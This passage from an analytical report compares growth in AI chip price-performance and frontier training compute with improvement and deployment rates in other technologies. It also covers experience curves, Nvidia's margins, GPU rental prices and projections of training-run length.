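The list mixes several kinds of metric, and the ranking changes somewhat when only similar metrics are compared. Nine of the metrics divide by money, as FLOP per dollar does. Among those, AI chips would rank third, behind optical telecommunications and MRI scanners. Another seven measure the output of a single object or connection, so they are the natural comparison for peak FLOP/s per chip, which would rank fifth among them, behind wireless, memory chips, processors and LEDs.

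Only two of the 30 series run past 2011, and the one for aircraft stops in 1975. AI chips in the 2020s would therefore rank fifth against what other technologies achieved in earlier decades, and some of those technologies have since changed pace. For example, the series for genome sequencing ends in 2004, shortly before new machines sharply cut the cost.

### How much the rank depends on the estimate

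3D printing, CT scanners, processors and LEDs improved at nearly the same rate, between 1.44× and 1.46× a year, so revising the AI figure by a few percentage points can move it four places in the ranking. The next table ranks other estimates of hardware progress individually among the 30 technologies.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Log slope | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, older trends | 1.75× | 0.560 | 2nd |
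| Chip price-performance, top of 90% interval | 1.66× | 0.507 | 2nd |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip, starting in 2017 | 1.6× | 0.470 | 4th |
| Chip price-performance, central estimate | 1.49× | 0.399 | 5th |
| Computation per dollar, 2026 trends | 1.43× | 0.358 | 9th |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip, starting in 2018 | 1.41× | 0.344 | 9th |
| Chip price-performance, bottom of 90% interval | 1.36× | 0.307 | 11th |

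The computation-per-dollar figure from Epoch AI's 2026 trends is a better basis for a ranking than the older one, which probably includes gains from shorter number formats and depends on estimated prices for Google's chips.

The starting year affects the rank of peak speed per chip more than sampling error does. The low end of Epoch AI's interval (1.36×) would rank eleventh and the high end (1.48×) fifth, but the estimate that starts in 2017 would rank fourth.

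*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers a longer period but only one manufacturer, tracking Nvidia's data center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled roughly every 5 years and power consumption every 15. Subtracting the logarithmic growth rate of price from that of speed gives the growth rate of speed per dollar, and subtracting that of power instead gives the growth rate of speed per watt.

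| Nvidia data center chips | Log slope | Growth per year | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 0.485 | 1.62× | 3rd |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 0.439 | 1.55× | 4th |
| 32-bit speed | 0.415 | 1.51× | 5th |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 0.347 | 1.41× | 9th |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 0.277 | 1.32× | 12th |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 0.20–0.21 | 1.23× | 14th |

These results suggest that performance per dollar should rank slightly lower than fifth. The subtraction is rough because fast 16-bit arithmetic arrived partway through the period the price trend covers. But even the 16-bit figure is below 1.49×, and the 32-bit figure is lower still.

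Chips often sit idle waiting for data from memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write that data, has grown less than half as fast as 16-bit speed (last row). Calculations limited by bandwidth therefore gain much less from a new chip than its peak speed implies, and FLOP per dollar overstates the improvement for them.

AI chips hold the same position in cost data from other technologies as they do in the MIT data. Among the 53 technologies whose costs Farmer and Lafond found to be falling significantly, only four improved faster than 0.40 a year: DNA sequencing (0.84), hard disks (0.58), transistors (0.50) and DRAM (0.45). Laser diodes follow at 0.36, and the next is polyester fibre at only 0.12. AI chips therefore belong to a small group of fast improvers whichever estimate is right.

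Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies have more erratic costs. They measured this as the standard deviation of the yearly change in the logarithm of cost, and fitted a line to it:

standard deviation = 0.02 + 0.76 × improvement rate

For a technology improving at 0.40 a year, this gives a standard deviation of 0.32, so a year with almost no progress or with twice the usual progress would not be surprising. The uncertainty in an average rate is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years.

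The rank of AI chips is provisional because Epoch AI's price-performance data cover only two and three-quarter years. Nearly all the gain also came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to one new generation of chips. With typical volatility, an average over this short a period has a standard error of about 0.20. Changing the rate by that much in either direction would put AI chips anywhere from second to fourteenth.

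### Ranking total training compute by mistake

Growth of 5× a year in total training compute is a log slope of 1.61. If total compute were added to the list of improvement rates, it would rank first, at about 2.5 times the rate of optical telecommunications, or 2.1 times if compute grew 4× a year. Comparing 400% annual growth with the published "65%", which is a log slope, would inflate the ratio to about six.

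About 0.40 of the 1.61 growth rate comes from more computation per dollar and 1.21 from higher spending. Spending growth alone would therefore top the list, at nearly twice the rate of optical telecommunications, even though spending more does not improve the chips.

The error grows quickly in a forecast. At 1.49× a year, a developer with a fixed budget could do about 54 times as much computation after ten years. At the rate of optical telecommunications, the gain would be about 670-fold. If total compute grew 5× a year, it would rise almost 10 million-fold over the decade, and at the 1.49× rate the developer would have to spend about 180,000 times as much.

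The total speed of leading AI supercomputers would also rank first, with a log slope of 0.92. This measure leaves out growth in running time, but about half of its growth comes from adding chips.

### Comparison with rates predicted from patents

Singh and colleagues used patents to predict rates of improvement, and their highest rate, for network-management software, is often written as 228.8% a year. If that were ordinary percentage growth, performance would multiply by 3.3 each year (a log slope of 1.19), and total training compute would appear to be growing faster than that.

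However, the researchers fitted their formula to the MIT rates, so its prediction is a log slope. That slope corresponds to growth of 9.9× a year, which is faster than total training compute has grown.

Press coverage can easily mix the two conventions. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives the rate for integrated chips as 36.5% in a chart caption and 42% in a quotation. The caption is close to the measured log slope of 0.363, while the quotation is closer to the 41% annual growth from doubling every two years. The article also gives a different top prediction, 216%, for a category of software that exchanges information over multiple channels. If that figure is a log slope, it means growth of 8.7× a year.

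The prediction for computers was too high by a factor of about three. If the network-management prediction were too high by the same factor, the true rate would be about 0.74, which is still above the rate for optical telecommunications but less than half the log slope of total training compute.

The predictions are more useful for showing what is typical. According to MIT News, more than 80% of the 1,757 technologies improve at less than 25% a year. At 0.40, AI chips would be well within the fastest fifth. Most of the technologies predicted to improve faster than integrated chips are based on software and algorithms.

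### The falling cost of a benchmark score

The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has fallen much faster than the cost of a FLOP. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is a log slope of 2.56, nearly four times the rate of optical telecommunications. The cost of scoring 75% on one science exam, for example, fell from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later. Because this measure prices a finished model's test performance rather than arithmetic, the fall reflects better algorithms and more competition between sellers as well as cheaper hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in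 *The Price of Progress*, found a fall of 5–10× a year and estimated that better algorithms contributed about 3×, after allowing for hardware and competition. The rate also depends heavily on which output is priced. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices adjusted for model quality fell at a log slope of only 0.73, or about twofold a year, and that the cost per completed task had stopped falling because newer models use more tokens. All these figures describe the price of using AI, so none of them can replace the 1.49× in a ranking of hardware.

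## Comparing the scale-up with growth in size and deployment elsewhere

Total training compute combines higher spending with better technology, so a fair comparison needs other series that combine both. Some of these series track the largest project of its kind, such as the fastest supercomputer, while others track a total, such as all the world's solar panels. Frontier training compute is the first kind, because it covers only the largest runs. Of the series below, only AI chip sales have ever grown as fast as 4–5× a year, and that lasted about a year.

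### Solar panels

The cost of solar modules has fallen about 10% a year since 1980, according to Farmer and Lafond, while solar capacity has grown much faster. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) measures both trends over the same 41 years. Multiplying yearly output by the cost per watt gives the trend in spending on modules.

| Solar measure | Log slope | Growth per year | Growth over 40 years | Counterpart in AI |
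|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts per dollar | 0.121 | 1.13× | 130-fold | FLOP per dollar |
| Money spent on modules each year | 0.194 | 1.21× | 2,300-fold | Training cost |
| Watts produced each year | 0.315 | 1.37× | 300,000-fold | Training compute |

Cumulative production, which is close to installed capacity because panels last for decades, grew at almost the same rate as yearly output (0.318).

Solar output therefore grew 37% a year, but a buyer with a fixed budget got only 13% more each year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 62% of the growth, compared with about three-quarters for training compute. Solar belongs in the slower half of the technologies in the MIT data, but using capacity growth as its improvement rate would rank it level with magnetic storage.

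Forecasters model trends in cost and deployment separately. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), for example, forecasts module costs using a path of global deployment that is set outside the cost model.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because these figures cover the whole solar industry, while those for frontier compute cover a handful of training runs. The world's largest solar farm would be a closer counterpart to the largest run.

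### Wind turbines and other products

Growth in deployment is a poor guide to how much costs fall, as wind power shows. Over 19 years in the same dataset, cumulative wind capacity grew 1.43× a year, faster than solar, but the cost of turbines fell by only about 4% a year. Over the whole period, capacity rose roughly 600-fold while the unit cost halved.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to several products in Lafond and colleagues' data. The row for training compute uses Epoch AI's estimates of compute growth since 2020 and chip price-performance since 2023.

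| Product | Years of data | Yearly output | Output per dollar | Spending | Spending's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 19 | 1.40× | 1.04× | 1.35× | 89% |
| Frontier training compute | Since 2020 | 5× | 1.49× | 3.4× | 75% |
| Solar panels | 41 | 1.37× | 1.13× | 1.21× | 62% |
| Laser diodes | 12 | 2.03× | 1.34× | 1.51× | 59% |
| DRAM | 37 | 1.87× | 1.56× | 1.20× | 29% |
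| Transistors | 38 | 1.80× | 1.65× | 1.09× | 15% |
| Hard disks | 19 | 1.80× | 1.81× | 1.00× | 0% |

The share of training compute's growth that comes from spending falls between the shares for wind and solar. Growth that comes mostly from spending is typical of energy technologies, but not of memory chips and hard disks, where buyers spent little more each year and got far more for their money. Spending on training runs has grown about 3.4× a year, much faster than the 1.5× for laser diodes, the fastest of the other products.

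The sample probably flatters the other products, if anything, because it comes from Farmer and Lafond's set of technologies with falling costs.

### The fastest supercomputers

The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by how quickly they solve a standard set of equations using 64-bit numbers. The speed of the top machine rose 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023, or about 47,000-fold in total, according to an analysis that Pilz and colleagues cite. This is only slightly faster than the long-run growth in computation per dollar. The log slopes are 0.37 for the top machine and about 0.32 for computation per dollar, so spending may have grown by around 5% a year. That figure is rough because the two growth rates cover different periods, but it fits Pilz and colleagues' explanation that governments paid for most of these machines and raised their budgets slowly.

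The list has also become a worse guide to the largest machines. Companies have little reason to interrupt paying work to run the test, and Chinese owners stopped submitting results in 2022. The test measures 64-bit speed, which is a poor indicator of how fast a machine is at AI work. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar scores on the test, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers.

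Leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year from 2019 to early 2025, much faster than the Top500 leader. In the physical split, adding chips accounts for about half of that growth, but the newer chips also cost more and draw more power. Each row below divides the same growth in a different way, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

| Resource | Growth per year | 90% interval | Share of growth in speed |
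|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× | 51% |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× | 70% |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× | 76% |

The result measured by cost is close to the three-quarters estimated for training runs, although it comes from different data and leaves out running time. Speed per dollar grew about 1.3× a year. The individual cost estimates are uncertain, and Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of them to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

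The computing power of the fastest machine has grown much less steadily than the trend suggests. In the data from Pilz and colleagues, the record rose sevenfold from June 2019 to June 2024, or 1.48× a year, which is only slightly faster than the Top500. It then rose eightfold in nine months, when Colossus reached 200,000 chips. Part of that jump may be an artefact, because they had little information on Google's machines. Epoch AI later estimated that a Google data center in Nebraska already had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, more than three times that of the record holder they list for that June.

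The leading company machines also grew faster than the leading public ones, at 2.7× a year compared with 1.9×. The two most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, while Colossus, a company machine, cost an estimated $7 billion.

From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems kept pace with the largest training runs and had about ten times the speed the runs needed. With each chip counted at its fastest number format, the systems' speed grew 3.0× a year and the speed the runs needed grew 3.4×, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rest of the growth in training compute came from longer runs.

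### The largest AI data centers

Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. The record rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same total 8-bit speed) to 760,000 in May 2026.

The series is short, with ten data points, and its starting point is convenient. It begins with the launch of Colossus, when buildings funded by the investment that followed ChatGPT were starting to be finished. To test the effect of errors, Epoch AI randomly altered the capacities and opening dates 1,000 times, and most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year.

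Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that record power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3× a year. In logarithms, higher power accounts for about 70% of the growth in capacity. The rest comes from more computation per watt, which improved about 1.4× a year. The site with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, at 946, but Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity of any known site.

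The record for data center size can also plateau. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to exceed Colossus 2 by much until the second half of 2027, when two larger sites would bring the record back to its trend. The owner of a large data center may also divide its chips among many jobs, so a large data center doesn't necessarily mean a large training run.

### All the world's computers

Frontier training looks very different from computing as a whole in earlier decades. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion*, used more than 1,100 sources to separate how much of the growth in the world's computing capacity from 1986 to 2007 came from more devices and how much came from better ones.

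| | Number of devices | Speed per device | Total capacity | Share from more devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers | 8% a year | 49% a year | 61% a year | 16% |
| Special-purpose computers | 14% a year | 63% a year | 86% a year | 21% |

The first row covers machines such as PCs, servers and games consoles, and the second covers chips inside appliances, cars and monitors. In both, faster devices accounted for about four-fifths of the growth. In frontier training since 2018, faster chips have accounted for only about a quarter, and the rest has come from using more chips for longer.

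Hilbert's figures measure speed per device, not per dollar, so they could include some growth from people buying more expensive computers. They also assume that every computer runs all the time, so longer use cannot raise the total, although it does raise training compute.

### Whether fivefold growth is unusual

Training compute has grown faster than any of the other measures of computing size.

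| Series | Kind | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | Record | Since 2020 | 5× |
| Largest AI data center | Record | August 2024 – May 2026 | 3.3× |
| Leading AI supercomputers | Record | 2019–2025 | 2.5× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | Total | Since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Computing power of all Nvidia AI chips | Total | Since 2019 | 2.3× |
| Special-purpose computers worldwide | Total | 1986–2007 | 1.9× |
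| General-purpose computers worldwide | Total | 1986–2007 | 1.6× |
| Top500 leader | Record | 1994–2023 | 1.45× |

The rate for AI chips sold comes from Epoch AI's dashboard, and the rate for Nvidia chips comes from Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's production.

Only the first row includes growth in running time. Without the 1.4× a year that longer runs added, training compute would have grown about 3.6× a year, close to the rate for the largest data centers.

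The four rows below it come from the same AI boom, so they are not independent comparisons either. Outside AI, the fastest growth in any of these sources is in the cumulative production of laser diodes, at 2.3× a year over 12 years of data.

Other measures have grown fivefold or more in a single year. For example, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Training compute is unusual because it has sustained such growth for many years. Among the ten largest models, it grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024.

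### Small starting budgets

AI developers could multiply their spending so quickly partly because they began with so little. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortized cost of the computing hardware OpenAI used to develop GPT-3, including experiments, was about $4 million. The Summit supercomputer, which was already running, had a purchase price of about $200 million. An amortized cost is not directly comparable with a purchase price, but a technology company could clearly afford far more than $4 million.

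Grok 4's training run had cost an estimated $500 million by July 2025, more than 100 times as much as GPT-3's development. Another hundredfold increase would bring the cost of one run to $50 billion. That is more than the capital cost of the entire New Carlisle data center, which was $35 billion when the site was the largest known, according to Epoch AI. US investment in all computing infrastructure was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

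However, a small start does not guarantee fast growth. Solar production also started small, with less than a megawatt of cumulative output beforehand, and grew only 1.37× a year over the 41 years of data.

One difference is probably that AI developers could take a growing share of an existing supply of chips, while most of solar's growth required new factories. The largest training run still uses a small part of all AI computing. By Epoch AI's estimate, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, roughly 500 times the compute of Grok 4's training run. The largest run can therefore grow faster than the total supply for some time. If the run grows 5× a year and the supply 2.5×, the ratio of supply to run halves each year.

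### How fast growth slowed elsewhere

The sixfold growth in AI chip sales came from a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and it ended within about a year. Growth has averaged 2.5× a year since 2024. It may still be slowing, but Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

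Growth in solar capacity slowed more gently in percentage terms as the installed base grew. Cumulative capacity rose 35% a year from 2010 and reached 654 gigawatts by the end of 2019, according to *Challenges for the future of tandem photovoltaics* (2021). But yearly installations rose by a fairly steady 12 gigawatts each year, a shrinking percentage of a growing total. The 130 gigawatts installed in 2019 increased capacity by only 25%.

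Growth in computing capacity can slow for reasons other than slower spending. In Hilbert's data, the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew 82% a year from 1993 to 2000 and 56% a year from 2000 to 2007. The number of computers grew slightly faster in the second period, so the slowdown came entirely from the speed of each machine, whose growth fell from 70% to 42% a year.

Output of transistors and DRAM rose at least 1.8× a year for almost 40 years, mostly because each dollar bought more. Spending on solar modules and on DRAM also grew for roughly four decades, but at only about 20% a year. For solar, the total increase was 2,300-fold. At 3.4× a year, spending on training runs would grow by the same factor in a little over six years.

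Deployment can also stop growing because people have enough of a product. The number of devices for storing information, from books and video cassettes to hard disks, grew about 8% a year from 1986 to 1993. After 2000 it levelled off at around 22 per person. Total storage capacity still grew 28% a year from 2000 to 2007, mainly because the switch to digital formats let people compress more information into the same space.

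## Whether spending itself makes hardware improve

Higher spending may itself increase the computation each dollar buys, so the two may not be separate sources of growth in training compute. If manufacturers make better chips because they make more of them, higher spending is partly responsible for the improvement. Heavy buying can also temporarily reduce the computation each dollar buys, because chips in short supply cost more.

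### Wright's law and Sahal's relation

In 1936, Theodore Wright observed that aircraft became cheaper to build as manufacturers built more of them. This pattern is known as Wright's law or the experience curve. In the standard form, given in *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), unit cost is proportional to z^(−α), where z is cumulative production and α is the experience exponent. Each doubling of z multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). If α is 0.32, cost falls by 20% per doubling, which is about what Wright found for aircraft.

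Moore's law, in its general form, says instead that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much manufacturers produce. The two laws imply different causes but can fit the same data, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. The derivation takes three lines:

1. Cumulative output grows exponentially, with log slope g: z = z₀ × e^(gt)
2. Cost falls as a power of cumulative output: c = c₀ × (z/z₀)^(−α)
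3. Substituting the first line into the second gives c = c₀ × e^(−αgt)

Cost therefore falls exponentially over time, at a rate of m = αg. Conversely, if cost falls at a steady rate m, whatever the reason, and output grows at a steady rate g, a plot of cost against cumulative output will show an experience curve with an exponent of m/g.

### An experience curve for AI chips

The computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, and price-performance grew 1.49× a year from 2023 to 2025. If both rates held over the long run, cumulative output would also grow 2.5× a year. Price-performance would then grow in proportion to cumulative output raised to the power ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 = 0.40 / 0.92, or about 0.44. At that exponent, each doubling of cumulative output would cut the cost of computing power by 26%.

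The calculation behind this apparently strong learning is partly circular because it measures output in computing power, not in chips. Computing power sold equals the money spent on chips multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys, so better price-performance raises output by itself. If buyers spent the same amount every year while price-performance improved 1.49× a year for unrelated reasons, output would also grow 1.49× a year. The exponent would then be exactly 1, and cost would appear to fall by 50% with each doubling.

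The exponent of 0.44 is price-performance's share of the logarithmic growth in computing power sold, so it repeats the accounting split for the chip industry and adds no information about causes.

Counting chips avoids part of this problem. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Measured in logarithms, more powerful chips account for 28% of that increase. If speed per chip has grown 1.41× a year across the industry, as it has in frontier training, the number of chips sold has grown about 1.8× a year. The next table combines that growth in chip sales with the long-run rise in Nvidia's chip prices, 1.21× a year.

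| Output measured in | Cost measured per | Output growth per year | Change in cost per doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Unit of computing power | 2.5× | −26% |
| Chips | Unit of computing power | 1.8× | −38% |
| Chips | Chip | 1.8× | +26% |

These rates come from different datasets, so the results are rough, but the choice of unit alone can determine whether they show rapid learning or rising costs.

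### Forecasts based on output and on time

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with several rivals on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of cost and production data. For each past year, they fitted every formula to the data up to that point and compared its predictions with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but its lead over Moore's law was small and of borderline statistical significance. The test also favored Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, because it used the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

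The two laws did about equally well because output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. The exponents the researchers measured were also close to those Sahal's relation predicts. A formula based on yearly production alone, which represents economies of scale, did significantly worse in short-range forecasts. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that learning matters as well as scale.

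Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions only when production does not grow at a steady rate. If production suddenly accelerates, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. AI chip sales surged in 2023, and price-performance began to rise quickly in mid-2024. This could be a delayed effect of the surge, but Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips in early 2024, so much of the engineering was probably under way before the surge began. One episode with one new generation of chips is not enough to tell.

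Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, tested Sahal's relation on 28 technological domains, mostly using patent counts in place of production. Performance followed an exponential trend over time in all 28, and time explained at least 70% of the variation in its logarithm. Patents explained less than half of the variation in nine of them. In an earlier version of the study, they noted that performance kept rising exponentially even in domains where patenting did not. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across many designs, while experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory.

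This is some evidence against experience as the main cause. However, patents measure inventive effort, not manufacturing experience, and the researchers had production data for only one domain, integrated circuits.

Funk and Magee (2015) showed in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* that some technologies improve before anyone manufactures them commercially. Experience in commercial production cannot explain those early gains, but demand may still have contributed to them if the prospect of future sales helped pay for the research.

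### Wartime production as a natural experiment

A close fit between output and cost does not show which one caused the other, because lower prices also lead people to buy more. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines US military production during the Second World War, when demand had little to do with price because the armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting. Orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so output, experience and time did not all move together, unlike in most data.

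One example is an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Monthly production peaked at 400 that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per vehicle kept falling. Accumulated experience explains this better than the current scale of production does, although general improvement over time would look similar for a single product.

To separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, the researchers combined data on many products in three datasets. They estimated how much costs changed with experience and how much they would have changed each month without it.

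| Data | Experience exponent | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the fall in cost due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.22 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 military products | 0.06 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 0.11 | 7% | 54% |

Experience and the time trend were therefore about equally important overall. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion.

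The labour data are the most detailed but do not measure total cost, and factories may have saved labour by installing more machinery. The contract-price result is the least secure. The effect of experience disappeared when each branch was given its own time trend, though the margins of error were large. The researchers also had to estimate how many units manufacturers had made before the war. Under any plausible estimate, the time trend accounts for at most about 70% of the fall in cost.

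Wartime production is the best evidence that demand can lower costs, but it may not apply to AI chips. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas nearly all the recent gain in chip price-performance came from buyers moving to new designs.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also cite a closer parallel, Irwin and Klenow's 1994 study of DRAM memory chips. It found that experience with one generation of chips helped with the next in only two of seven cases, but that manufacturers learned a lot from one another, even across borders.

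Higher sales can also improve chips by paying for research and new production capacity, even without any learning on the factory floor. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in the autumn of 2026. Even the wartime study could not separate the effect of learning from that of research spending that rose along with production.

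### Scarcity, prices and profits

Price-performance depends on what buyers pay, not on what chips cost to make. The two are related as follows, with all growth rates as log slopes:

growth in FLOP per dollar = growth in FLOP per dollar of production cost − growth in the ratio of price to production cost

When demand outruns supply, manufacturers can raise that ratio, and measured price-performance then grows more slowly than the technology improves.

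Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, with a gross margin of 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, so customers paid about $4 for every $1 of that cost. At a 50% margin, the same products would have sold for about half the price, and each dollar would have bought about twice as much computing power. At 1.49× a year, chips take about 1.7 years to improve by that much.

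Scarcity is only one possible reason for such margins. Nvidia's designs may be better than its rivals', and gross margin leaves out the cost of research. A high margin also doesn't affect how fast price-performance grows, as long as the margin stays the same.

Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% in the following quarter, which would lower the ratio of price to cost from about 4.0 to 3.5. Buyers would get 13% more for their money if the whole change came from lower prices, but nothing extra if it came from higher production costs.

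Production costs can also reflect scarcity. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the cost of each part of a B200 and puts Nvidia's margin on the chip at about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000. Memory accounts for $2,900 of the production cost, while the silicon that does the calculations accounts for less than 15%. Nvidia's production costs include its suppliers' profits. If a shortage doubled the price of memory, a B200 would cost 45% more to produce, even with no change in manufacturing technology.

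Rental prices respond to shortages much faster. On October 1, 2026, the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17–21%, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026). Customers paying the new rates got 15–17% less computation per dollar from the same chips. By late November, the shortage had eased, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

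In the week to November 28, the rental price of a B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the price of a B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Reported rental prices also depend on how analysts collect them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but $3.53 in advertised offers. Switching between the two measures would introduce a false change equal to more than seven months of normal progress. Measuring trends in rental cost therefore requires a single source over several years.

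### Accounting and causation

The split between spending and price-performance still holds for a single developer, because a developer on a fixed budget could have bought the new chips while the rest of the industry spent more. Manufacturing experience comes from all the chips the industry makes, and the largest training run uses only a small share of them. Longer training runs require no extra chips, so they add no manufacturing experience.

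How much hardware would have improved if nobody had spent more on AI chips depends on how much of the improvement came from experience. The next table assumes that training compute grows 5× a year, measures experience in computing power and ignores scarcity.

| Share of price-performance growth due to experience | Price-performance growth with flat industry spending | Share of training compute growth that depends on higher spending |
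|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49× a year | 75% |
| Half | 1.29× a year | 84% |
| All | Slows towards zero growth | 100% |

In the middle row, experience still grows when spending is flat, because chips get cheaper and the same money buys more computing power each year. The wartime result was a share of roughly half, but nobody has measured the share for AI chips.

Spending can also have the opposite effect, since the rush to buy chips created a scarcity that probably raised their prices. A shortage can raise prices within weeks, while experience and research take years to improve chips. To measure the net effect, researchers would need data on manufacturers' costs as well as their prices, and a large change in orders unrelated to the chips' quality.

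## Projecting training compute when spending growth slows

Spending on training runs depends on budgets, and the computation each dollar buys depends mostly on engineering, so their growth may slow at different times. A projection therefore needs a separate growth factor for each, and multiplying these factors gives the growth in training compute.

### Three cases for spending

Grok 4's training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost an estimated $500 million. At that price, a $1 billion run would use about 10^27 FLOP. The table shows projections five years ahead, assuming that computation per dollar keeps growing 1.49× a year, as it has for AI chips since 2023.

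| Spending growth per year | Cost of a run after five years | Compute growth per year | Doubling time of compute | Compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | $525 billion | 5.2× | 5 months | 4 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 1.5× | $7.6 billion | 2.2× | 10 months | 6 × 10^28 FLOP |
| None | $1 billion | 1.5× | 1.7 years | 7 × 10^27 FLOP |

Compute in the first row grows slightly faster than the measured 5× a year (a doubling every 5.2 months) because the rates for spending and for chips come from different data.

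Raising annual growth in chip price-performance from 1.36× to 1.66×, the two ends of its 90% interval, multiplies the five-year result in any row by 2.7. The five-year results in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 525.

The last row describes one developer with a flat budget in an industry that keeps growing. If the whole industry stopped increasing its spending, chips might also improve more slowly. If half of their improvement comes from manufacturing experience, they would improve 1.29× a year, and compute would rise 3.6-fold in five years instead of 7.3-fold.

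### How long a run can last

A developer commits to chips and training methods when a run starts, so a shorter run that starts later can use better ones. Suppose chips and methods together improve exponentially at a continuous rate of r per year, and the model must be ready by a fixed date. A run of L years must start L years before that date, so its effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−rL). This is largest when L = 1/r.

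Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that hardware price-performance grows 1.35× a year. The log slopes are 1.10 and 0.30, which sum to r = 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/r, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Runs have been getting longer by 1.4× a year, and at that rate the longest would reach the best length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Algorithmic progress is the main reason to keep runs short, since with hardware progress alone the best length would be more than three years.

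Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a looser limit of one year on training runs. It compares the compute used to train 42 frontier language models with what the hardware behind 19 of them could have done in a year. Actual compute grew 4.8× a year and the compute possible in a year grew 3.2×, so the two trends meet in March 2029. Epoch AI gives two 90% intervals for this date, February 2028 to November 2030 and 2026 to 2036. The wider one seems more realistic for a trend fitted to 19 models.

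Once runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as the computing power behind each run. That computing power grows 3.2× a year by the fitted trend, but Epoch AI also cites 2.4× a year for the computing power used in frontier training.

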